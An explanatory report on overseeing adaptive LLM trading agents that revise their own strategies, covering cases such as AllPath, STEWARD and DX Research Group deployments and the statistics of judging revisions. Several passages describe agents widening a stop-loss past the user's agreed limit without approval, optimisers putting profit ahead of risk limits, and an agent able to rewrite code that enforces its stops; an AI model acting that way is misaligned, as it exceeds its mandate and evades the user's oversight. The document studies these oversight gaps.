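# Oversight of trading agents that change their strategies after deployment

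## What an adaptive trading agent is and who can oversee it

A trading agent is software that chooses and places trades for a user. In most agents released to the public in 2026, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) reads market data and picks what to buy or sell. An adaptive trading agent also changes its own strategy based on past trades. "Strategy" here means everything that determines what the agent trades: its rules, parameters, instructions and memory. The agent may therefore be using a different strategy in April from the one its user agreed to in March.

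Suppose a user approves a strategy for a single stock. The agent may buy 40 shares at $200 each, for $8,000, and must sell them all if the price falls below $170. This stop-loss, an automatic sale at a set price, limits the planned loss to about $1,200. Over the next month, the price dips below $170 several times. Each time, the agent sells, the price recovers, and the agent buys back at a higher price. The agent concludes from this record that the stop is too close to the market price and lowers it to $150, which raises the planned loss to $2,000. Whether this breaks the user's mandate (the goals, permitted assets and risk limits the user authorised) depends on the user's original request, which nobody has gone back to check.

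Asking the user to confirm every order would not have helped. A fall to $165 triggers a sale under the old rule but not under the new one, so the user would have had no order to confirm. Trade approval, where the user confirms a single order before it goes out, is a different safeguard from change approval, where the user confirms a revision before it takes effect. A revision is a specific proposed change to the strategy, written so that the user can compare it with the current version.

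A user can easily have control over an agent's individual orders without having control over changes to its strategies. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a self-revising agent that has run since August 2026 on simulated money at live prices. Its strategies are readable files with rules such as "sell all if the price is below 170", and every night the agent reviews its day and proposes revisions. For two and a half weeks, each proposal needed Zhang's approval. Over the next five weeks, 56 revisions took effect without approval after passing automatic checks. During that period, in the second half of September, seven stock orders still went to Zhang for confirmation. Among the revisions that changed a selling price, four moved a stop closer to the market and five moved one further away. Zhang interprets these as the agent following prices up and down, which is more benign than loosening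 stops after losses, but this is one user's account of their own system.

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied 2,627 closed positions, most of them simulated, from four agents that their own company builds. They found that the agents' stops stayed about as tight after losses as before. But company staff design the framework those agents work in, so this is weak evidence about agents with more freedom. Developers can also change what a strategy does as thoroughly as an agent can. Between 13 and 25 August, during an infrastructure migration, a configuration flag switched off the agents' stop-loss execution altogether.

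### The trading terms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A position is what the account holds as a result, and its value moves with the market until another order closes it. Leverage means holding a position larger than the trader's own money could buy. With $1,000 and five times leverage, a trader holds a $5,000 position, so a 10% fall loses $500 and a 20% fall loses the full $1,000. The trading venue normally forces the position closed before the loss gets that large, which traders call liquidation.

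A backtest runs a strategy over past prices to see what it would have earned. A paper account trades at live prices with simulated money, so nobody could have fitted the strategy to those prices in advance. But its orders never reach the market, so the simulation has to estimate the prices real orders would have got.

Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. The same arithmetic works for a single asset: Bitcoin, in the figures of Naja and colleagues, went from $82,210 on 10 May 2026 to $58,625 on 30 June, a drawdown of 28.7%. Volatility measures how widely returns scatter around their average. It is usually the standard deviation of daily returns, scaled up to a year by multiplying by the square root of the number of trading days (365 for crypto, which never closes). Bitcoin's came to 47.5% over the study's window, or about 2.5% on a typical day. The Sharpe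 ratio sets return against volatility:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) ÷ volatility

A strategy that returns 12% a year with 16% volatility, while government bills pay 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Two strategies with the same ratio can have very different worst months.

### Fixed, retrained and self-revising

A fixed algorithm applies the same rules until a person edits them, though its orders vary with the market. AllPath contains one, a program without a language model that compares prices with the written rules every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours and acts when a condition holds.

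Many firms retrain their algorithms. Staff fit the model to newer data, test the result and release it on a date they choose. Customers may not be told, but a person decided to make the change, and the firm can compare the new version with the old.

When an agent revises itself, that moment of decision disappears unless someone builds it back in, because the same software places the losing trade, diagnoses the loss and writes the new rule. An agent's behaviour can also change without a new rule. The agents that Naja and colleagues studied run on a model that nobody retrains while they trade, but they can look up their past trade instructions with the profit or loss on each, and they are told to use that record. Two copies with different histories could treat the same market differently, so memory has to count as part of the strategy.

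### How agents reached ordinary accounts

In mid-2025, there were almost no packaged products of this sort for retail customers. Chmiel (2026) reports in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts between January and June 2026. Most used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a broker expose its trading functions once and accept whichever model the customer prefers.

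The products differ in what they let the agent do. Some let it only read the account. Interactive Brokers lets it draft orders, which the client must approve in a review tab. Since 27 May, Robinhood (2026) has let customers connect their own agents to a separate account. The agent can trade there without approval, but it can reach only the money the customer has put in that account. No launch in the survey that Chmiel reports lets an agent withdraw or move client money. These differences are mostly about who approves an order. The US broker Public comes closer to change approval, since its in-house agent proposes workflows for the customer to approve.

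Some brokerage customers have adopted trading agents, but uptake is small. Robinhood first let agents trade shares, and had added options and crypto by the time Crowdfund Insider published *A New Era of Trading*. Over 150,000 of its customers had opened agent accounts by early October, according to finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026). That is roughly one in 190 of the 28.7 million funded customers Robinhood (2026) reported for the end of September in its monthly operating data, and some of the agent accounts may be inactive. The StockBrokers.com guide *Best Brokers for AI Trading Agents in 2026* lists seven brokers that met its criteria. It leaves out Charles Schwab and E*TRADE because neither offers its own connection. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Moomoo's US chief executive, who has a commercial interest in agent trading,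 said agents might execute some 20% of the broker's volume by the end of the year.

People disagree about whether this is good for amateurs. Semafor was concerned about handing new technology to investors who tend to panic when markets dip. But Angel Gutierrez, an options trader in the Journal's report, values his agent because he sees it as a version of himself without emotions.

Professional traders are less enthusiastic about trading agents. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports in November that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the public results so far tend to support them. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, in which the startup Nof1 gave each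 of eight leading models $10,000 in each of four two-week contests. Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. The contests were short and far from rigorous, and developers have released stronger models since.

Trading agents can nonetheless operate in retail accounts. Bloomberg found that financial firms still want a human in the loop when real money is at stake. A retail customer may supervise an autonomous account less closely than a professional trading desk would accept.

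### Who can notice a change

Five parties could in principle oversee a change of strategy. The rewritten stop from the opening example is a fair test of what each would see.

**The user.** Robinhood sends its customers a notification for every trade and shows them a live activity feed and their running profit and loss. Agents also preview some orders. These features all concern trades, so they would not show the customer that an agent had moved a stop from $170 to $150, which produces no trade on the day it happens. To find the change, the customer would have to look inside the agent's files or ask the agent.

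The **developer** who builds and runs an agent can record everything, including the instructions the model received and the reasons it gave. With a connected agent, this role is divided between different parties. Colin Edsman, another investor in the Journal's report, runs a team of Claude agents from his laptop and keeps their portfolio at Robinhood. Anthropic supplies the model and Edsman supplies the setup, but neither has to keep a full history of the strategy.

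**The broker** sees orders, holdings and cash. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' agents. In the same announcement, it promises that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. These statements are compatible because investigating a complaint takes much less work than continuous monitoring. But if an agent fails to sell, the customer has little to complain about until the loss occurs.

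**The exchange** receives orders, usually through a broker and without the reasoning behind them. Until the price passes $170, it receives the same orders under the old stop as under the new one. After that, the only difference is that a sell order doesn't arrive, and the exchange had no reason to expect one.

**The regulator** depends largely on what firms record and hand over. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, classed AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 supervisory report. FINRA warned that agents could go beyond what a user intended and recommended that brokers track what agents do. As of June, Chmiel reports, no regulator had written rules specifically for agents in retail accounts, so who is responsible has to be settled under existing law.

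### The DX Research Group record

The developer has the fullest view, so the most detailed evidence tends to come from developers. The DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents for crypto markets, wrote two papers about systems it built and ran itself. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first deployment, DX Terminal Pro. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is a longer study that covers that deployment and a second one.

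DX Terminal Pro ran for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users deposited 4,984 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network, into 3,505 vaults, which are program-controlled accounts on a blockchain (a public ledger of transactions). The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends more on attention than on any business, and paid 2.3% on every swap. All vaults used the same language model, Qwen3-235B, which chose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or do nothing for each vault.

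Users steered the agents with five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could add free-text instructions with a priority and an expiry date. They could also pause an agent or force it to sell everything, but they could not choose ordinary trades. The agents could trade but could not change the settings or the strategy text, and the laboratory kept the model, the prompt template and the checks on orders fixed throughout. Barton and colleagues could therefore trace an action from the user's settings through the model's reasoning to the trade. The run is good evidence on how agents carry out a mandate, but much weaker evidence on agents that rewrite their own rules, because these agents could not do so.

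The second fleet, DXAP, had more room to adapt because its agents could write to a memory and set their own triggers for acting later. Between 8 June and 15 August 2026, users created 500 to 599 of them, depending on how one counts, with 91 to 117 active at a time. The agents had the same five sliders and free text, and they traded perpetual futures (contracts that track an asset's price and never expire) on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Most ran on paper accounts that started with $10,000. The real-money trades came from six of 19 users. If 19 is the whole user base, as the wording suggests, the several hundred agents reflect the choices of very few people.

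The paper-trading results are inflated. The simulation filled every order at the live price, ignored the periodic funding payments that real holders of these contracts make or receive, and liquidated losing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would. Barton and colleagues disclose these flaws, report that the second fleet lost money, and list three earlier findings that they had to retract. These disclosures make the record easier to believe than a vendor's success story, but outsiders can check only part of it. The first fleet's trades and settings are on a public blockchain, while the laboratory keeps the second fleet's raw logs and publishes only aggregate figures.

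Comparing the two fleets is also risky because they differed in market, fees, models and season. Although one used real money and the other mostly did not, the comparison cannot isolate how having real money at stake affects an agent or its user. Neither deployment compared agents whose users approved changes of strategy with agents whose users did not. Zhang's system ran first one way and then the other, but only for a single user with no money at risk.

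## How a trading agent changes its strategy after deployment

The stop in the opening example could have moved from $170 to $150 in several ways. An optimiser could have refitted it on last month's prices. The agent could have stored a lesson about dips and recoveries, or edited the rule in its strategy file. Or the company that supplies the language model could have released a version that follows the same instructions less strictly, so that the agent holds on at $165 although the file still gives $170. Each of these changes exposes the user to a larger loss, but they happen at different speeds and leave different records, so a reviewer would have to look for them in different places.

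Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, describe learning after deployment as a loop. An agent acts in an environment, the environment returns feedback, and an optimiser uses the feedback to alter the agent, which then acts again. For a trading agent, the environment is the market and the feedback is mostly profit and loss. The optimiser's task is to find

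best A = the A in S that maximises O(A; I)

where A is a configuration of the agent, S is the set of configurations the optimiser may choose from, I is the task and its data, and O is the score. Both S and O matter to a user. If S includes different stop prices, the stop can move. If O is profit, the optimiser picks the most profitable stop, even one that breaks the user's limit on losses, unless someone has written that limit into S or O. Fang and colleagues report that most such pipelines put task performance ahead of safety constraints.

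*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes its parameters, context, tools or structure in response to its own experience, to perform better later. The change has to persist, and the agent has to start some of the learning itself. A user of a trading agent needs a wider definition, because a scheduled refit or a vendor's model update can also change what the agent trades, whether or not the agent started it.

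### Refitting parameters on a schedule

Many strategies are fixed formulas with adjustable numbers, such as "sell if the price falls x% below its recent peak". Periodic re-optimisation searches for the numbers that would have done best on recent prices and puts them into the live strategy, without changing the formula.

Retail traders can already buy software that refits a strategy after deployment. MultiCharts' *Self-Adaptive Trading*, an undated help page from a trading-software vendor, explains how to run the refit once, on demand or on a recurring schedule. The search for new parameters can take up to 12 hours, during which the strategy keeps trading on its current ones. If the new parameters qualify, the software pauses the strategy, cancels its open orders and saves its current position. It then recalculates the strategy from the start of the price history with the new parameters and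 resumes live trading. If the protective stop is one of the cancelled orders, the position stays open without it until the strategy restarts.

Human review of the new numbers is optional. One tick-box makes the software wait for manual confirmation before applying them, and another makes it apply them only if they beat the old ones by a percentage the user sets. If neither is ticked, the software applies any numbers that differ from the current ones. A further option lets it use the results of a search that ran out of time. Saving a report of the optimisation is also optional. After the change, the strategy's performance report reflects the new numbers, and MultiCharts warns that it will probably differ from earlier results. A user who opens the report to see how the old numbers performed may therefore see results for the new ones.

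A refit can include the stop-loss itself. Dempster and Leemans (2004), in *An Automated FX Trading System Using Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, built a system for trading the euro against the dollar, with a stop that follows the best price reached so far at a distance x. The system periodically retunes x along with four other settings. For each setting, it tries 15 random values around the starting one, keeps the best and moves on to the next. "Best" means the highest utility over a past period:

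U = a(1 − ν)R − νΣ

Here R is the average profit, Σ is the sum of squared losses divided by the sum of squared gains, a is a constant, and ν is the trader's aversion to risk, which the tests varied from 0 to 0.9. The trader chooses ν and the system chooses x. A trader who sets ν to 0.5 has agreed to a trade-off between profit and risk but not to a particular stop, so the system can widen the stop without breaking the agreement.

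This measure of risk is also unaffected by scale. If every gain and loss doubles, R doubles and Σ stays the same, so a profitable strategy scores higher at twice the size. This system could not raise its score that way because it always traded one unit of currency. But if the optimiser could also choose the size of the position, ν would not protect a user who cares about losing more than $1,200. Dempster and Leemans did keep one limit outside the optimiser's control, the loss at which the whole system shuts down.

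Dempster and Leemans calculate that the system earned more than 26% a year in a backtest on prices from January 2000 to January 2002. Retuning beat a fixed set of numbers at every level of risk aversion they tried, even though they had chosen the fixed numbers with knowledge of the whole period. This is reasonable evidence that retuning can help, though it comes from the system's designers and from past prices. In their preliminary results up to January 2004, profits grew more slowly.

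### Learning from each price change

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Moody and Saffell applied a version of it to currency trading in 1999, and the system of Dempster and Leemans uses it underneath the retuning. The rule for the position is

Fₜ = sign(w₀rₜ + w₁rₜ₋₁ + … + uFₜ₋₁ + v)

Fₜ is +1 if the agent is long (it gains when the price rises) and −1 if it is short (it gains when the price falls). The r terms are recent price changes, and each w is the weight on one of them. The weight u applies to the previous position, and v is a constant. If u is positive, the agent tends to keep its current position. The method is called "recurrent" because each position is an input to the next.

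The profit in each period is

Rₜ = Fₜ₋₁rₜ − δ|Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁|

where δ is the cost of trading, which the agent pays only when its position changes. To reward steady profits over erratic ones, the method keeps a running average A of the profits and a running average B of their squares. These give a running Sharpe ratio, A ÷ √(B − A²). The reward for one period, Dₜ, is the rate at which the latest profit pushes that ratio up or down:

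Dₜ = [Bₜ₋₁(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁) − ½Aₜ₋₁(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)] ÷ (Bₜ₋₁ − Aₜ₋₁²)^1.5

After each period, the method moves every weight a little in the direction that would have raised Dₜ. The size of the step is the learning rate ρ:

new w = old w + ρ × (change in Dₜ per unit change in w)

This example of one update uses invented numbers. The agent has only two weights, w = 0.4 on the latest price change and u = 0.2 on the previous position, with no constant and no trading cost. The agent is long and the price rises by 0.5 cents. It stays long because 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 is positive. The price then falls by 1 cent, so R = −1. Before this loss, A was 0.1 and B was 0.5.

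1. The effect of profit on the reward is (B − A × R) ÷ (B − A²)^1.5 = 0.6 ÷ 0.343 = 1.75.
2. The effect of the position on profit is the price change, −1. A less long position would have lost less.
3. The effect of the weights on the position needs a smooth curve, because the sign function jumps from −1 to +1 and has no useful slope. The curve tanh also runs from −1 to +1, and its slope at 0.4 is 0.856. Multiplying by what each weight applies to gives 0.856 × 0.5 = 0.428 for w and 0.856 × 1 = 0.856 for u. (The full method also traces the influence of the weights through earlier positions. This example treats the update as the first, so there is none.)
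4. Multiplying the three effects gives 1.75 × −1 × 0.428 = −0.75 for w and 1.75 × −1 × 0.856 = −1.50 for u. With a learning rate of 0.1, w falls from 0.4 to 0.325 and u falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

Before the update, an agent that was long would turn short when the price fell by more than 0.5 cents in one period (0.2 ÷ 0.4). After a single loss, it turns short when the price falls by more than about 0.15 cents (0.05 ÷ 0.325), less than a third of the earlier threshold. If the agent instead turns short after a dip and the price recovers, w falls and u rises, so it will hold through larger dips next time. This has the same effect as lowering the stop in the opening example, although no rule in the program mentions a stop.

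A developer can save the weights after every update, but the record would be hard to use. A reader can work out by division how large a price fall an agent with two weights tolerates, but when an agent has many weights on many past price changes, the tolerated fall depends on the whole recent path of prices.

The changes also come too fast for anyone to approve them. Dempster and Leemans used one-minute prices over an eight-hour trading day, which allows about 480 updates a day. Their system recalculates the position after each update, so the new weights can affect a trade within the same minute. Review is more practical if training happens in batches. Dempster and Leemans trained the model on about 2,000 prices, ran it on the next 500 and then moved the window forward, or roughly one training run per trading day. If the developer freezes the weights between runs, someone can test each new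 set before the agent trades with it.

Developers can also train a language model by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues describe agents that turn the results of their actions, or written criticism of those actions, into rewards and use them to update the model's weights. But the best-documented trading agents of 2026 change the text given to the model without changing its weights.

### Lessons that enter later prompts

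A language model has no record of yesterday's trades unless software puts one in its prompt. Agents with memory therefore save their actions and the results, summarise them, and retrieve some of the summaries for later decisions. General-purpose memory systems include Mem0, which extracts important facts and then adds, merges or deletes entries, and ExpeL, which turns past attempts into general rules (Gao et al.).

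*The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) credits TradingGPT, from 2023, with introducing a layered memory, which FinMem also used. FinCon arranged its agents as a manager and analysts and gave them "verbal reinforcement", in which written feedback replaces the numerical reward used in reinforcement learning. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) criticises the tests of these systems for using past markets, which the language model's training data may already have covered.

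Feng and colleagues' system, STEWARD, ran on live market data with a paper account from April to September 2026. Every evening, code calculated the results of recent trades and forecasts, and a language model labeled the trades and gave a cause for each bad one. The next morning, the agent that picked the portfolio read a summary. It included win rates over the last 45 days for small, medium and large purchases, so the agent could see whether its largest purchases had been succeeding. Another agent forecast the next day's market, and its prompt included its running hit rate. It was right in only 37% of its 38 directional calls.

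It is less clear how much this memory changed the trading. The share of the account that STEWARD invested tended to rise and fall with its recent forecasting record (a correlation of 0.34), as expected if the agent were learning to be cautious after mistakes. But the correlation was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several such relationships. When Feng and colleagues reran 20 mornings without the memory, the decisions barely changed. They think memory matters over longer periods, which a test of single mornings would miss. That is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

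An agent's memory can grow quickly. AllPath, the self-revising agent from the previous section, condenses its daily observations into notes every night. By the end of the study, Zhang counted 141 general lessons, 37 notes on stocks and 36 on strategies in the paper account. Each part of the memory is limited to a few kilobytes, so the agent has to merge or shorten old entries, and a log records every edit.

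A user can read these lessons, which is a big advantage over a list of weights, but it's still hard to tell which trades a lesson will change. For example, "This stock usually recovers after a dip" doesn't mention a stop. If a program enforces the stop at $170, the lesson has no immediate effect on it. If the language model decides when to sell, the same lesson might lead it to hold at $165, and a user who checked only the written rules would see no change.

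### Editing the written strategy

Some agents change their instructions directly. Gao and colleagues note that people often use "memory evolution" and "prompt optimisation" interchangeably, since both change the text given to the model. For a user, it matters more whether a program or a model acts on the text. A program carries out AllPath's rules, so an edited stop price takes effect every time, whereas a new sentence in a model's prompt only makes some decisions more likely.

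AllPath's nightly review starts with a code-generated briefing that contains the day's trades, the movements in each position and the full text of the strategies. During the period without human approval, each revision took effect within about two minutes of being proposed. All 56 revisions rewrote the strategy's thesis, the written reason for holding the position, and 49 also edited existing rules.

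Edits to the thesis deserve as much attention as edits to the rules. In AllPath's example file, the thesis for holding Nvidia lists what would prove it wrong, including data-centre revenue growth below 15% for two consecutive quarters. If an agent rewrites that passage, it changes the test for whether the user should still own the stock, and a reviewer who compares only the prices in the rules would miss the change.

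STEWARD edits prompts, and it changes them much more slowly. Once a quarter, a language model reviews the past 90 days and can propose up to three short additions to or deletions from other agents' prompts. On 30 September 2026, the system added an instruction that if the same stock appears as a missed opportunity on three or more evenings, the evening agent must recommend either buying or waiting and, if waiting, say what is preventing the purchase. Both systems keep old versions, so a user can see which words changed and when.

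The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that Gao and colleagues discuss, modifies its own Python code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. A trading agent with the same access could rewrite the program that enforces its stops. AllPath and STEWARD prevent this by letting the model edit only certain parts of the text.

### Changes the agent did not choose

A strategy can also change without the agent learning anything. Most of these agents send their prompts to a model that another company runs. In AllPath, the model names are configuration settings, so someone can switch models by changing one line, without touching the strategy files. The switch can also happen automatically. If a request from STEWARD still fails after up to seven retries, the software sends it to a model from a second vendor, so a network fault could determine which model makes the day's decisions.

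Replacing an agent's model could greatly change how it applies a rule such as "sell if the reasons for holding no longer apply", because the model has to interpret the rule. It does not affect a rule such as "sell all if the price is below 170" when ordinary code executes it. Fang and colleagues report that optimised prompts often transfer poorly between models with different reasoning abilities. If that holds in trading, months of lessons that worked with one model could be useless or harmful with the next. Their finding is about language-model agents in general and does not estimate the effect on trades.

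A change of model would not show up in the strategy file, the memory or the prompt. Fu recommends that trading agents log their prompts, the information they retrieve and the tools they use. The log also has to include the model's version, as STEWARD's does, for the user to detect a change of model. Even then, the user won't see the change in the log if a vendor alters a model without changing its name.

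People also change the text around the model. Before STEWARD's review in September, its operators revised several prompts and the list of stocks it could trade. Feng and colleagues say they therefore cannot use October's trading to isolate the effect of the instruction the system gave itself. A user who noticed different trades in October would have had the same difficulty telling whether the operators or the system had caused them.

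Higher fees can make a profitable strategy lose money even if its text stays the same. Suppose a strategy gains 0.3% on average each time it buys and sells, before costs. At a fee of 0.1% per order, it keeps 0.1%. At 0.2% per order, it loses 0.1%. A fixed strategy would keep trading at a loss, but an agent that learns with the recurrent rule would start to trade less, because its reward includes the cost δ. Dempster and Leemans deliberately set δ to a different value from the real cost of trading to make their system more or less selective.

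Faults in data feeds and connections can have similar effects. AllPath's broker once sent a reply that looked successful but had no order number. The system recorded orders that did not exist and marked five one-time rules as used. The rules stayed in the files but could not fire again until someone reset them. No automatic check caught this, and Zhang found it by reading the trading journal. In another incident, a missing piece of software stopped AllPath from closing an options position for two and a half hours after it had sold the related shares. During that time, the account held a combination of positions that was not part of the strategy.

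### Where a review could stop each change

Reviewers can check a new version before it trades only if there is a gap between its creation and its first use. When an agent edits a file, the gap already exists, because the agent has to write the new text before anything can use it. When an agent learns continuously, the developer has to create the gap by training in batches. When the agent moves to a new model, the developer can test that model before switching, provided the vendor gives notice and keeps the old one available. Some outside changes, such as a broken data feed, leave no gap, and the best a reviewer can do is pause the agent quickly.

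| Kind of change | Typical speed | Readable record | Where a review could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refit of parameters | As often as the user's schedule allows | Parameter values, if the user saves the reports | After the search ends and before the new values go live |
| Reinforcement learning | Up to once per price update | Saved weights, which are hard to translate into trades | Between training runs, if the developer freezes the weights while the agent trades |
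| Lessons in memory | Usually daily | Plain-language notes, with uncertain effects on trades | Before a new lesson enters a prompt |
| Edits to the strategy file or prompt | Nightly in AllPath, quarterly in STEWARD | Old and new text side by side | Between the proposal and its application |
| New model, prompt template or setting | Immediate | Nothing in the strategy file; version logs, if the developer keeps them | Before the developer makes the switch |
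| New fee or faulty data feed | Immediate | Fee notices, error logs and the trading journal | Before a fee takes effect, if there is notice; after a fault, only by pausing the agent |

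## Why trading results are a weak guide to which changes are good

Suppose the agent in the opening example lowers its stop from $170 to $150 and the account gains 3% over the next month. The gain is almost no evidence of whether the change worked, because a strategy with 15% annual volatility moves by about 4.3% in a typical month (15 ÷ √12). The agent may still record it as evidence that the change worked, and a user looking at the balance may agree.

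### How long one strategy needs

Start with a strategy that nobody changes. Say it earns m a year above the risk-free rate, with volatility σ. Over T years, luck typically moves its average annual return by about σ ÷ √T in either direction. The t-statistic divides the average return by that margin:

t = m ÷ (σ ÷ √T) = S × √T

where S = m ÷ σ is the annual Sharpe ratio. By convention, a result is significant if t exceeds 1.96, because a strategy with no edge gets that far from zero, up or down, only 5% of the time. The years required are therefore (1.96 ÷ S)². A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 3.8 years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 15.

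Even these figures are optimistic. After 3.8 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has only an even chance of passing, because its measured t-statistic is as likely to fall below 1.96 as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires an expected t-statistic of 2.8, which lengthens the waits to about 8 and 31 years. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) reports a trend-following strategy across 39 exchange-traded funds that returned 55% over nine years of data not used to design it, but its t-statistic was only about 1.5.

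Checking results more often doesn't help much. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) show in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that, for a strategy with no edge, the sampling error of the annual Sharpe ratio depends on the number of years of data, not on how many returns the trader records each year. An agent that reviews its profits every night learns about its average return no faster than one that reviews them every quarter.

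Win rates are noisy too. STEWARD's forecasting agent got 14 of its 38 calls right. If each call had an even chance of being right, guessing would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. So 38 calls are too few to tell whether the agent was poor at forecasting or just unlucky.

### Comparing the old version with the new

A revision raises a harder question, because the new version has to beat the old one and not just the risk-free rate. If both versions trade the same market over the same period, much of the luck is common to both and cancels out. The volatility of the difference between their returns is

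σ(difference) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation between them. With 15% volatility each and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 6.7%. Suppose the new version really is better by 2 percentage points a year, which most investors would be delighted with. The difference then has a Sharpe ratio of 2 ÷ 6.7 = 0.30, and it needs about 43 years to reach 1.96. After one month, the better version is ahead 53% of the time. After a year, it is ahead 62% of the time.

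This calculation also assumes that somebody keeps the old version running, for instance on a paper account. Usually the old version stops when the new one starts, so the user can only compare results from different periods. Because the two versions then trade under different market conditions, the correlation between their returns falls to zero, and each version would need more than 400 years of results.

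A higher correlation shortens the wait only if the gain stays the same. At a correlation of 0.99, a gain of 2 points would show in about four years, but a revision that changes returns so little seldom adds that much. A gain of half a point would take 69 years to show. The stop is an example of a small revision that is hard to test, because the two versions' results differ only when the stock dips below $170. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) uses a rule of thumb under which an average gain of 0.5% per trade, with results scattered by 6%, takes 576 trades to detect. If the stock dips below $170 three times a year, 576 trades would take 192 years.

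Zheng ran a similar check before testing strategies on 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds and found that comparing whole portfolios would take about 37 years of data. The experiments also show why it matters to subtract the market's return, which reflects luck the strategies share. When Zheng applied a set of statistical tests to total returns, they rejected a real edge with a t-statistic of 4 in every run, but they accepted it in 98% of runs when applied to returns above the market's.

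### What these figures assume

The formula assumes that each period's return is independent of the last. If good days tend to follow good days, a track record holds less information than the formula assumes. A correlation of 0.2 between one day's return and the next increases the required time by half, while a correlation of −0.2 reduces it by a third. Lo (2002) showed in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that, because returns can be correlated, multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not generally give the correct annual ratio. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) gives corrections for correlated returns and for volatility that changes over time.

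Making many independent bets shortens the wait for enough evidence, because it raises the Sharpe ratio. Gencay points out that a high-frequency firm making thousands of trades a day can gather enough evidence in months. With a Sharpe ratio of 5, gathering it would take about eight weeks. A retail agent that holds a dozen related stocks makes far fewer independent bets.

The least realistic assumption is that the effect of a change stays constant. A lower stop may help in a market that recovers from its dips and hurt in one that keeps falling. Over 43 years the market will have done both, so the average effect may not describe either condition. Hedge Fund Alpha, a trade site, argues that the statistical corrections described below address selection but cannot protect a genuine strategy from a change in market conditions. I think this is right, and it makes the problem worse, because the user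 needs decades of data and the older data may no longer apply.

### Picking the best of many attempts

An agent cannot wait 43 years to compare both versions, but it can backtest them on decades of past prices in minutes. If it backtests 20 versions and keeps the best, however, the test above no longer works.

Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of N independent worthless strategies will on average show a ratio of

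E(max) ≈ (1 − γ)Z(1 − 1/N) + γZ(1 − 1/(eN))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 20:

E(max) ≈ 0.423 × 1.645 + 0.577 × 2.088 = 1.90

Someone who tries 20 useless strategies on a year of prices should expect the best one to have an annual Sharpe ratio near 1.9. With ten strategies, the figure is 1.57. Over T years, the expected ratio is divided by √T. Bailey and colleagues therefore warn against trying more than 45 independent configurations on five years of data, because beyond that number chance alone would be expected to produce a ratio of 1. Over a single month, the best of 20 would show an annual ratio of about 6.6.

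A learning agent can easily run this many trials. Dempster and Leemans's currency system runs 75 each time it retunes. These trials are correlated, because a stop at $150 and a stop at $151 produce almost the same trades. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore corrects for an effective number of independent trials, which is smaller than the number of configurations but takes some judgement to estimate.

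Stop-losses are easy to overfit in this way. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices, which contained no real pattern to find, and searched about 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of under 1% that its true ratio was below zero. In a similar demonstration, *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a strategy with a ratio of 1.59 on one stretch of random prices and −0.18 on the next.

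When prices are random, choosing the past winner does no harm on average. But the 2014 paper shows that when a strategy's cumulative performance tends to drift back to a long-run level, the best past performer is likely to do worse than the others later, because its good run was partly a deviation that then reverses. A stop chosen because last month's dips all recovered could fail in the same way.

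### Correcting for the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction. Instead of asking whether a strategy beats zero, it asks whether the strategy beats the best result that chance would produce from the same number of trials:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − aSR + ¼(b − 1)SR²)]

SR is the Sharpe ratio per period and n is the number of returns. SR₀ is E(max) multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The denominator adjusts for returns that are lopsided (skewness a) or prone to extremes (kurtosis b), and Φ turns the result into a probability. The usual pass mark is 0.95.

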